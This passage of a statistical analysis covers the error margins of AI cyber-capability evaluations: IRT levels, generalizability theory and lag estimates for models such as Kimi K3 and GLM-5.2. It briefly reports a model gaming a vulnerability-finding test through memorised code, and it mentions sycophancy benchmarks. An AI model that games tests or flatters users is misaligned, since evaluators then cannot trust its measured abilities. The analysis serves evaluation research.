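If we assume a scatter of 10 percentage points, estimating a model's capability from its ARC-AGI score alone, with a slope of 0.21, would give a standard error of 1.9 index points, compared with 5.0 for WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. A model with scores on several benchmarks gets a narrower interval because the separate deviations partly cancel.

Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch reports 90% intervals, whereas CAISI reports 95% intervals. If the errors are roughly normal, multiplying Epoch's margin of error by 1.19 gives the 95% equivalent.

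## When whole areas of cyber skill were not tested

The margin on an IRT level covers chance error on the tasks a model took. Kimi K3 was tested only on the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, while every other model on the chart was tested on more tasks, covering more areas of cyber skill. Kimi K3's level might have been quite different if it had also taken CTF challenges, and an evaluator can use the results of models that took both to estimate roughly how different.

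### The Kimi K3 assessment

In their July 23, 2026 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI attribute the selective testing to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup, but do not say what the obstacle was. The reason probably had little to do with how well Kimi K3 would have done on the other tests. But the remaining tests were not a random sample of cyber skills, because the institutes kept one exploit development benchmark and one cyber range.

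In the results table, the leading models' flag share and GLM-5.2's count of full exploits come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which took them from the institutes' charts.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flags captured | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Vulnerabilities with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
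| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete takeovers of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3's 32% is about five of the 16 flags per vulnerability, which is also the number of flags for running the patched code and triggering the bug. Kimi K3 will have missed some of those and captured some higher ones, but on average it got about as far as a reliable crash. GLM-5.2 captured about four flags per vulnerability, and the leading US models captured about twelve.

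Refusals do not explain the low score. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on the range.

### What the wider interval covers

The institutes charted overall cyber capability using an approach they describe as inspired by item response theory. They estimated Kimi K3's level from ExploitBench alone, without using the result on The Last Ones. This was still the case when they updated the page on August 12, more than two weeks after the planned release of the weights.

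If each vulnerability counts as one result, 41 tasks at a 32% success rate give a standard error of

1/√(41 × 0.32 × 0.68) = 0.335 logits, or 58 points,

and a 95% margin of ±114 points. This margin describes how far the level might move if the institutes had used another 41 V8 vulnerabilities. In the one-parameter model that CAISI described in early July, it would be just as wide if the 41 tasks had covered every area of cyber skill. The institutes tell readers that Kimi K3 was tested in fewer areas, but they do not mention any separate allowance for this in the interval.

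### Models have uneven skills

This allowance would be unnecessary if each model were equally good at every kind of cyber task. CAISI's July table includes four models with measured scores on both of its current cyber benchmarks. The last column below is the CTF logit minus the ExploitBench logit, calculated before rounding.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench, logits | CTF, logits | Difference |
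|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% | −1.30 | −0.43 | 0.87 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% | −0.49 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% | −0.38 | 0.87 | 1.25 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are close only on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 116 capability points on ExploitBench but trails it by 39 on the CTF benchmark. The 39-point gap could be due to chance, but the 155-point swing between the two benchmarks is harder to explain by chance. The swing's standard error is about 33 points using CAISI's published margins, or about 59 if the flags for one vulnerability are as strongly correlated as Mythos Preview's results suggested (ρ = 0.4).

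UK AISI found a similar unevenness in GLM-5.2. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI points out that a stall can mean the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going, and the step counts do not distinguish the two.

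All four models in CAISI's table did better on the CTF benchmark than on ExploitBench, by 0.72 logits on average. IRT accounts for this shared difference by treating the ExploitBench tasks as harder for everyone. Errors arise when a model's own difference departs from the average. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.5 only on ExploitBench and assumed the usual difference would have predicted a CTF score of 59%, when the actual score was 70.5%. Testing it on ten times as many V8 vulnerabilities would have led to much the same prediction, because GPT-5.5's advantage on CTF challenges does not appear in its V8 results.

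### Calculating the added error

The standard deviation of the four differences, with n − 1 in the denominator, is 0.42 logits. Some of that is sampling noise, which the evaluator should remove first. To convert a published standard error to logits, divide it by p(1 − p). For GLM-5.2's CTF score, this gives

0.029 / (0.393 × 0.607) = 0.12 logits.

Averaged over the four models, the squared errors of the two benchmarks add up to 0.018. The variance of the differences is 0.174, so the spread that remains is

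√(0.174 − 0.018) = 0.40 logits, or 69 points.

This is the typical amount by which a model's CTF level departs from what its ExploitBench level would suggest. To predict Kimi K3's CTF level from ExploitBench, add it to the chance error by squares:

√(58² + 69²) = 90 points.

The 95% margin is then ±176 points, compared with ±114 for chance alone. Kimi K3's ExploitBench score of 32% is −0.75 logits, and adding the average difference of 0.72 gives a predicted CTF score of 49%, with a margin from 26% to 73%. The CTF scores of all four models in the table fall within that range, so we cannot tell from the ExploitBench result whether Kimi K3 would match GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.5 on CTF challenges.

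An overall level is easier to estimate than the level on an untested benchmark, because part of it was tested. If overall capability means the plain average of the two levels, half of it comes from ExploitBench, and only half of the 69 points counts:

√(58² + 34²) = 68 points, with a margin of ±132.

A broader definition of cyber capability might average K equally important areas, of which the evaluator tested one. If models are about as uneven across the other areas as they are across these two, the added error is

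69 × √((1 − 1/K)/2),

which is 34 points for two areas and approaches 49 as the number of areas grows. The table compares the resulting standard errors for 41 vulnerabilities with those for an imaginary ExploitBench of 410.

| What the ExploitBench result should estimate | Added error | Total with 41 tasks | Total with 410 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development in V8 | 0 points | 58 points | 18 points |
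| Average of ExploitBench and CTF levels | 34 | 68 | 39 |
| Average over many areas | 49 | 76 | 52 |
| CTF level alone | 69 | 90 | 71 |

Ten times as many tasks would reduce the error by more than two thirds for V8 exploits but only about a fifth for the CTF level. At 41 tasks, chance still accounts for most of the error in either average, so the institutes' interval may be less misleading for Kimi K3 than for a model with 410 results from one area.

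### How crude the figure is

A standard deviation estimated from four models is very imprecise. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation, before removing noise, runs from 41 to 270 points. Leaving out GPT-5.5 lowers the estimated added error from 69 to 43 points. The calculation can still show that the error is large enough to matter, but it is too imprecise to establish 69 points as a general figure for cyber evaluations.

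An evaluator can allow for the small number of models by predicting the CTF score directly from the observed differences. With four models, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, and the average difference is itself uncertain, which adds a factor of √(1 + 1/4). The margin is then

3.18 × 0.417 × √1.25 = 1.48 logits,

and the predicted CTF score for Kimi K3 runs from 18% to 81%. This interval includes chance error on both benchmarks, since that error was already present in the observed differences. It assumes that Kimi K3 departs from the average pattern about as much as the other four models do.

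The direct method also avoids a possible double count. The calculation that led to 90 points used CAISI's small published errors for ExploitBench to remove noise from the differences, but treated each vulnerability as a single result when adding chance error afterwards. If the published errors are too small, some of the 69 points is chance error on ExploitBench, and the added 58 points count it again. The direct method removes only the CTF noise from the variance of the differences, which gives 69 points for the whole error in predicting the CTF level. So 90 is cautious, and 69 may be closer.

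The scores are not quite comparable either, because a model can capture many ExploitBench flags without completing an exploit, whereas a CTF challenge counts only if the model solves it. Mythos Preview captured 57% of the ExploitBench flags in CAISI's test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the model built complete exploits in 56 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, or 14%. The setups may have differed, but most of the gap is probably because the first percentage counts flags and the second counts complete exploits.

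Flag shares also distort the logit scale at the low end. Nearly every model runs the patched code on nearly every vulnerability, which earns it two of the 16 flags with little effort. If we assume that all four models captured those two flags every time and score them on the other 14, GLM-5.2 drops from 21% to 10% and Mythos Preview from 57% to 51%. The spread of the differences, before removing noise, rises from 72 to 99 points. Scoring only arbitrary code execution would also change the results. Kimi K3 is about 330 points behind the leading US models on flags, but at least 400 points behind on code execution, where it had no successes in 41 tasks against an average of 20. The 400-point figure assumes the upper limit for Kimi K3's success rate.

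Finally, with only one benchmark for each area, the calculation cannot separate skill from the peculiarities of the two tests. CAISI capped messages on one and tokens on the other, and some models may do better under one kind of limit than the other. Familiar material could also help some models more than others. The security company Irregular tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code. Code that the model remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). If a model has already seen more of one benchmark's material than the other's, its scores will differ for reasons unrelated to the areas the benchmarks are supposed to represent.

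### Generalizability theory

The calculation above is a small example of generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Generalizability theory divides the single error term of classical test theory into parts with separate causes. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains this distinction and then applies the method to essay grading, where some of the error comes from the raters and some from the writing tasks.

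For cyber tests, the score of a model on a task is the sum of

- an overall average;
- the model's general capability;
- the difficulty of the area;
- how much better or worse this model does in this area than its general capability and the area's difficulty would suggest;
- a remainder that includes the particular task and chance.

The fourth part is the model-by-area interaction. Suppose its variance is I and the variance of the remainder is R. If every model takes the same t tasks in each of the same a areas, the error variance for comparing their average scores is

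I/a + R/(a × t).

This formula has the same form as the one for repeated attempts, with areas in place of tasks and tasks in place of attempts. Adding tasks to each area reduces only the second term. The formula omits the difficulty of the area because it affects every model equally, but difficulty does matter when models were tested on different areas, unless a statistical model such as IRT corrects for it.

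The generalizability coefficient, G, compares real differences between models with this error. If V is the variance of general capability between models,

G = V / (V + I/a + R/(a × t)).

A coefficient of 1 means the scores would rank models the same way on any other selection of areas and tasks, and 0 means they carry no information about general capability. An evaluator first estimates V, I and R from models with complete results (a G-study), then uses the formula to work out how many areas and tasks a future test needs (a D-study, for "decision").

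In CAISI's table of four models and two benchmarks, V is about 0.31 and the error variance for one benchmark is about 0.087, both in squared logits. The error variance is half the variance of the differences, because each difference contains the error of two benchmarks. G is therefore 0.31/(0.31 + 0.087) = 0.78 for one benchmark and 0.88 for the average of both. These values depend on which models are in the table. GLM-5.2 is far behind the others in overall capability, and the same unevenness in a group of closely matched models would give a much lower G.

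*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the theory to benchmarks scored by a language model, turns the error variance into the smallest difference that a test can detect between two systems:

1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

With 0.087, that is 142 points. If two models were tested only on ExploitBench, their scores would have to differ by about that much to show that one is better at cyber tasks in general. Kimi K3 trails the leading US models by about 330 points, which is well above this threshold, but it leads GLM-5.2 by only 67, which is below it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* also warns that running more items is "futile" for reducing one component of the error in such benchmarks. More V8 tasks cannot measure CTF skill for the same mathematical reason.

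*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, by Stanford computer science student Ethan Ho, applies generalizability theory to cyber agents. Ho gave four models thirty minutes each to test a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant for weaknesses. Ho then analysed a safety score, which covered, among other things, whether the target stayed available and whether the models exposed private data. Differences between models accounted for 75.0% of the variance in this score, the model-by-scenario interaction for 22.2%, and the scenarios themselves for 2.8%. The generalizability coefficient, G, was 0.87 for the two scenarios together. The formula gives 0.77 for one scenario and 0.93 for four.

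Ho's values for one and two scenarios are almost the same as those from CAISI's table, but this is weak support because safe conduct is a different quality from capability, there were only eight runs, and Ho does not treat the results as a definitive ranking. The individual results do illustrate unevenness well. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 known weaknesses on the website and 2 of 10 in the water plant, while Claude Haiku found 7 of 11 and 8 of 10.

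Larger studies outside cyber give different estimates of the size of the interaction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks with four kinds of scaffold, the software through which a model receives its task and uses tools. The model-by-benchmark interaction accounted for 58.8% of the random variance. G was 0.25, but with so few models its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is consistent with anything from a worthless ranking to a fairly dependable one. Leaving out the benchmark on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised G to 0.58.

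*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found far less unevenness in leaderboards of AI agents. The benchmark-by-model interaction accounted for only 1.5 to 2.2% of the variance, depending on which model the researchers left out. These shares look smaller partly because the total variance includes large differences in difficulty, about 26% from benchmarks and 33% from tasks within benchmarks. Difficulty shared by all models does not affect their ranking, so the interaction should be compared with the variance between models. Still, the result gives reason to suspect that two cyber benchmarks with different scoring rules may exaggerate how uneven models are. The study also found that removing an informative benchmark changed its reliability estimates more than removing a model did, and it recommends spending on better benchmarks and more tasks before adding models with few results.

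Under this theory, the interaction cannot be estimated for a model like Kimi K3 with results from only one area, so the evaluator has to use an estimate of its size from other models. If Kimi K3's training made its skills unusually uneven across areas, its ExploitBench results would not show this.

### Evidence from other kinds of task

The Last Ones provides the most direct check, because the same institutes tested the same models. If we treat steps completed like flags captured, Kimi K3's 17 of 32 steps is 0.13 logits, the leading US models' 28.5 is 2.10, and GLM-5.2's 11 is −0.65. Kimi K3 is then about 340 points behind the leading US models, compared with 330 on ExploitBench, and 134 points ahead of GLM-5.2, compared with 67. The close match on the first figure is partly luck, because the steps follow one another in a single attack and the group of leading US models may differ between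 the two tests. But the order of the models is the same, and a network attack requires skills that ExploitBench does not test, such as using stolen credentials and moving between machines.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds three more suites, which the company ran on its own copy of the model:

| Suite | What it tests | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
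| Atomic Tasks | Bounded technical problems | Strong, several hard challenges solved | Not stated |
| CyScenarioBench | Attacks with many dependent stages | At least one verified solve | No solves |
| FrontierCyber | Open-ended research on real targets | No verified solves | No validated security impact |

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to record a verified solve on CyScenarioBench in Irregular's tests. Closed models had done so in early 2026. Irregular concludes that Kimi K3 is substantially more reliable over long tasks than GLM-5.2, while the best closed models keep a clear advantage on the hardest evaluations. These findings match the order on ExploitBench and The Last Ones, and make it less likely that Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is confined to browser exploits.

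Irregular gives no success rates for Kimi K3, however, so we can't place its results on the capability scale. Atomic Tasks seems closest to the missing CTF results, since the challenges Kimi K3 solved involved cryptographic attacks, forged certificates, memory corruption and browser exploitation. Without other models' scores on the same challenges, "strong" could describe a model at GLM-5.2's level or at GPT-5.5's. FrontierCyber doesn't separate the two open-weight models, because neither got a confirmed result.

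Later tests suggest that GLM-5.3 ranks roughly just above Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, which Irregular called the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's judgement therefore places Kimi K3 below GLM-5.3, but it does not show how Kimi K3 would perform in the areas where it was never tested.

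GLM-5.3 also illustrates how much the choice of areas can matter. CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US models, while Barry, using Epoch's cyber index, put it six to seven months behind closed models. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat all five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test on web applications by the security company A Security. GLM-5.3 found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities per run and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93%. Each application had only 14 vulnerabilities, so the two models differed by about one vulnerability per run, and the order among the best models could easily be chance. The models also ran inside A Security's system of four agents, which may have done some of the planning that weaker models find difficult. Even so, a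 model's position on web flaws may differ a good deal from its position on browser exploits or long network attacks.

Results from outside cyber are a poor guide to Kimi K3's untested cyber skills. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's own table of results, the model ties with GPT-5.5 at 93.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and is slightly ahead of it on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 is far behind the leading US models. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose safety filters block advanced offensive cyber requests. This hypothesis rests on an accusation by a US official. If it is right, a prediction of Kimi K3's CTF score from its general benchmarks would be too high, and its cyber skills could also be uneven in a way that those of the four models in CAISI's table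 are not.

The most useful new evidence on Kimi K3 would be a result on ordinary cyber tasks. In July, UK AISI said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other open-weight models once the weights were public, but it does not seem to have published the results. A single attempt at each of UK AISI's 70 narrow tasks would measure Kimi K3's level across several skills with a margin of about ±81 points at best, compared with ±176 points for a prediction from ExploitBench.

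## Comparing two models tested on different tasks

If UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on its 70 narrow tasks, readers could compare it directly with GLM-5.2, which has already been tested on all 70. Most readers of a capability chart want this kind of comparison. Its margin of error depends on how many tasks each model was tested on and how many tasks both were tested on.

An evaluator can compare two models in three ways, from most to least trustworthy:

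1. Compare their results on the common tasks and ignore the rest.
2. If they share too few tasks, fit an IRT model to the whole table, so that other models help connect them.
3. If only published scores are available, subtract one from the other and combine the two margins.

A common-task comparison doesn't require an estimate of task difficulty, because both models attempted the same tasks. An IRT comparison assumes that each model's capability carries over from one benchmark to another. Subtracting published scores also assumes that the scores are on the same scale and, in its simplest form, that their errors are independent. But a common-task comparison can also mislead if the shared tasks are mostly short, because the order of the models may reverse on the rest. In the earlier ten-task example, model A led on the short tasks but scored lower overall.

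### Pairing the results task by task

For each common task, take the share of attempts that model A solved and subtract the share that model B solved. The average of these differences is A's estimated lead, and its standard error is

(standard deviation of the differences) / √n.

This is usually smaller than the error from treating the two scores as unrelated. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

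standard error of the lead = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B ),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, which makes r positive. If an evaluator happened to pick hard tasks, both scores fall and the lead changes less. With equal standard errors, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error of the lead by 29%, and a correlation of 0.8 by 55%. If two models were good at opposite kinds of task, r would be negative and the error would grow.

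Pairing helps only with claims about similar tasks in general. If the claim is about the benchmark's own tasks and both models took all of them, the only error comes from variation between attempts at the same task. This variation is independent for the two models, so pairing doesn't reduce it.

With one attempt per task, the results fit in a small table. In this invented example, two models took the same 100 tasks:

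| | B solved it | B failed it |
|---|---|---|
| A solved it | 47 | 3 |
| A failed it | 13 | 37 |

Model A scores 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 60%. Model B scores 60%, with an interval from 50% to 70%. The intervals overlap, and a reader might conclude that the models are equally good. But the standard error of B's lead is

√( (0.16 − 0.10²) / 100 ) = 3.9 points,

where 0.16 is the share of tasks that only one model solved. The interval for the lead runs from 2.4 to 17.6 points, which excludes zero. An exact test agrees. If the models were equally good, each of the 16 tasks that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time. Without pairing, the interval would have run from −3.7 to 23.7.

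Overlapping 95% intervals do not prove that two models' scores are equal, even when the errors are independent. In that case, if both scores have the same standard error s, their intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92s apart, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 2.77s apart. If the two models' intervals do not overlap, the interval for the difference excludes zero whatever the correlation between the errors, provided that both models' intervals include all the relevant errors.

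The same table also gives B's lead in capability points. In the one-parameter IRT model, when only one of the two models solved a task, the odds that it was B are e^(θ_B − θ_A), whatever the task's difficulty. B's lead is therefore ln(13/3) = 1.47 logits, or 255 points, with a standard error of √(1/13 + 1/3) = 0.64 logits, or 111 points. The 95% interval is wide, from about 37 to 473 points, because the 84 tasks that both models solved or both failed give no information about the difference between them.

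### UK AISI's 70 common tasks

In UK AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models, every model made five attempts at each of the same 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

The text gives no margin for these matches, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that two models each succeed on about half of the attempts and are as consistent on the same task as o1 was on Cybench. Each score would then have a standard error of 5.7 points, and the error of the difference depends on the correlation:

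| Correlation between the models' task results | Standard error of the lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 points | ±16 points |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | ±11 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | ±9 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | ±5 |

The study could miss a 5-point difference on similar tasks, even between two models with very similar strengths. GLM-5.2's match holds at all four difficulty levels, but it is much weaker evidence at the expert level because that level has only eight tasks. With a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error there could be as large as ±30 points.

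UK AISI also checked the matches on all 96 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and they did not change. The lags of four and five months therefore stay the same when the 26 omitted tasks are included and the token budget is raised at the same time.

The check does not show that the scores stayed the same, or even that the differences between the models did. The closest match is a coarse measure because the closed models came out months apart, so an open-weight model could gain or lose several points and still be closest to the same one. Because the two test sets share 70 tasks, the check also has limited power to detect a difference on the other 26. If we ignore the change in budget, the lead on the full suite is

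(70/96) × lead on the 70 tasks + (26/96) × lead on the other 26.

If two models tied on the 70 tasks but one led by 18 points on the other 26, its lead on the full suite would be only about 5 points. UK AISI could test this better by reporting the 26 tasks separately. The budget also increased when the tasks were added, which might have cancelled out an effect of the added tasks.

An evaluator comparing two models' capabilities should never choose the common tasks based on the models' results. UK AISI compared costs using only the tasks that both models solved on every attempt, on which Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. That is a sensible way to compare the cost of success, but it can't be used to compare capability, because both models score 100% on those tasks by definition.

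### Combining common tasks with other links

When two models share only a few tasks, an IRT fit can use the rest of the table as well. In the earlier invented example, one linking model connected an older and a newer model, and the newer model's estimated lead had a standard error of 87 points. Suppose the older and newer models had also taken 41 common tasks, with an even chance on each. Those tasks alone would give the lead a standard error of 77 points if their difficulties were known. A fit that weights each route by its precision would have an error of

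1 / √(1/77² + 1/87²) = 58 points.

The evaluator should compare the direct and indirect estimates of the lead before combining them. If they differ by more than about 228 points (1.96 × √(77² + 87²)), chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the linking model probably has uneven skills. The direct estimate is then safer.

The margin of error for the difference between two models' levels should come from the fit itself, for example by resampling the tasks, refitting, and recording the difference each time. The published margins for the two levels are not enough to calculate it, because the errors in those levels may be correlated. If both models were tested only on ExploitBench, any error in the estimated difficulty of its tasks shifts both levels equally and leaves the difference unchanged.

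### Subtracting published levels

Readers of published charts often have nothing but two levels and their margins. In May 2026, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a level of 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini a level of 749 ± 46. These levels cover five domains, of which cyber is only one, but the arithmetic would be the same for a cyber chart. The difference is 51 points. If the errors are independent, its margin is

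√(28² + 46²) = 54 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 105. In terms of odds, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task could be anything from 2% lower to 83% higher. The comparison does not establish which model is more capable, but a lead of 80 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro is far more plausible than a lead of 80 for GPT-5.4 mini.

The interval, which assumes the two models' errors are independent, only just includes zero. A correlation of 0.12 between the errors would be enough to exclude it. The errors could be correlated because the models took many of the same tasks, but that depends on whether the margins of error account for the choice of tasks, which CAISI does not say.

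A better comparison uses the eight benchmarks where the May table has scores for both models. Rounded to whole percentages, DeepSeek V4 Pro is ahead on six and tied on two, although one of the ties involves its imputed CTF score. If the models were equally good, one or the other would win all six untied benchmarks only 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because three of the six are mathematics contests that test similar skills. Still, these benchmarks suggest a small real lead, and a paired analysis of the individual tasks, which only CAISI can do, could probably settle whether it is real.

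The common benchmarks also leave out ARC-AGI-2, for which GPT-5.4 mini appears to have no score. CAISI called the two levels similar and used GPT-5.4 mini as a reference for a cost comparison, which requires only a rough match.

Sometimes even the scale is missing. The Straits Times compared GLM-5.3, which succeeded in 3 of 13 attack scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 9 of 10 in somewhat different tests. If the models were equally capable and both sets of scenarios were random draws from one pool, the probability of a difference this large would be about 0.3% by Fisher's exact test. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the test cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra had easier scenarios or more attempts at each. Irregular could reduce that doubt by reporting both models' results on any scenarios they shared.

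### Turning capability points into months

Governments and journalists often express the difference between models as a lag, the number of months since the leading models were at the new model's level. The calculation uses a line fitted to the leading models' levels by release date. If the line rises by β points a month and is G points above the new model's level on the day the new model was released, the lag is G/β months.

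The error converts in the same way, but the line has an error of its own. If s is the standard error of the model's level, and s_f is the standard error of the line at the date when it passed that level, then

standard error of the lag = √(s² + s_f²) / β.

CAISI reports a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro but not the slope, so applying this takes some guesswork. GPT-5.5, which was new at the time, scored 460 points higher, which suggests a slope of up to 58 points a month over the eight months. Opus 4.6 was two months old and scored 199 points higher, which suggests only 33 points a month over the other six. The table assumes 50 points a month and a 95% margin of ±60 points for the line, except that the last column uses 33 points a month.

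| 95% margin of the model's level | Margin of the lag, level only | With the line's error | With the line's error, at 33 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±28 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | ±0.6 months | ±1.3 months | ±2.0 months |
| ±114 points (41 tasks at 32%) | ±2.3 | ±2.6 | ±3.9 |
| ±132 points (the same, with an allowance for uneven skills) | ±2.6 | ±2.9 | ±4.4 |

Most of the error comes from the fitted line for a broadly tested model, but from the model's estimated level for one tested on 41 tasks. The last two rows are only a rough guide to Kimi K3, because CAISI's cyber chart has its own slope. When the slope is very uncertain, the interval for the lag is lopsided, and the evaluator should instead repeatedly resample the results, refit the line and recalculate the lag.

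In its July report, CAISI shades a Working–Hotelling band around each trend to show the region of plausible lines. The band covers the whole line at once, so it is wider than an interval for a single date, by about 30% if the line is fitted to ten models. A reader who uses the band to estimate the line's error at one date will therefore slightly overestimate it.

The fitted line is also probably a little too high, and the lags a little too long. CAISI fits the line to models that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country, and such record scores are partly luck.

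A lag in months also doesn't measure how far ahead the best models are now. GLM-5.2's cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, but GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by 31 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI has observed came in April 2026, after Opus 4.6 was released.

### Published lags for open-weight models

UK AISI calculates lag by finding the closed model that performs most like the open-weight one and counting the months between their releases, rather than by using a trend line. Release dates therefore limit the lags it can report. GLM-5.2's lag is four months if it is matched with Opus 4.6 and almost seven if it is matched with Opus 4.5, so the published difference between its lags on narrow tasks and cyber ranges is just the time between two successive Anthropic releases.

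The table lists the matches for two open-weight models. Where CAISI named a comparable model but gave no lag, the lag shown comes from the release dates.

| Open-weight model | Tasks | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
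| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Changing the tasks shifts each model's lag by about three months. The security research firm Lyptus Research found that open models lag by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That study used 291 tasks and measured time horizons at a 50% success rate. Its result lies between UK AISI's figures of 4 and 7 months, so the choice of tasks could explain all the variation among the three figures.

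That may not be the only explanation, because UK AISI's narrow tasks and ranges also have different token budgets, and the studies tested different models. UK AISI's finding that the lag narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months now is plausible but not firmly established. The two ranges overlap, and each lag depends on which closed models were available for comparison.

A November 2026 study by the testing company Vals shows how task choice affects the gap between models, though it doesn't estimate a lag. WIRED reported the study, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises the results. Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted-access OpenAI model, achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to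 use one company's network to reach another's, they achieved 27 and 21 of the 31 objectives. The gap on the logit scale was about 200 points in that scenario and about 80 for the two scenarios together. If the overall percentages are plain averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek must have been about three percentage points ahead in the easier one, so testing on that scenario alone would have shown no lag.

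### Token budgets and time limits

Two models can take the same tasks under different conditions, and error estimates based on the number of tasks don't include the error this causes. Token budgets can matter more than the choice of tasks. In Lyptus Research's study, GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The study also found that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the larger budget had the same effect as ten months of progress, which is longer than any lag in the table. A study that gave closed models ten million tokens and open ones two million could report a large lag between equally capable models.

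UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same amount. About 8% of its tasks went unsolved until the limit was raised from 10 to 50 million tokens. UK AISI gives the illustrative example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so a fivefold increase in budget would raise the success rate by about 12 points. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones, so a fixed correction would not work for every model.

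If the evaluator has kept full records, they can correct for unequal budgets by counting only the successes that the model with the larger budget achieved before reaching the smaller limit. This correction is exact only if the limit did not affect the model's behaviour. In ExploitBench, optional coaching prompts the model to consolidate its results once it has used 75% of its turns, so a long run cut off at the smaller limit is not equivalent to a short run.

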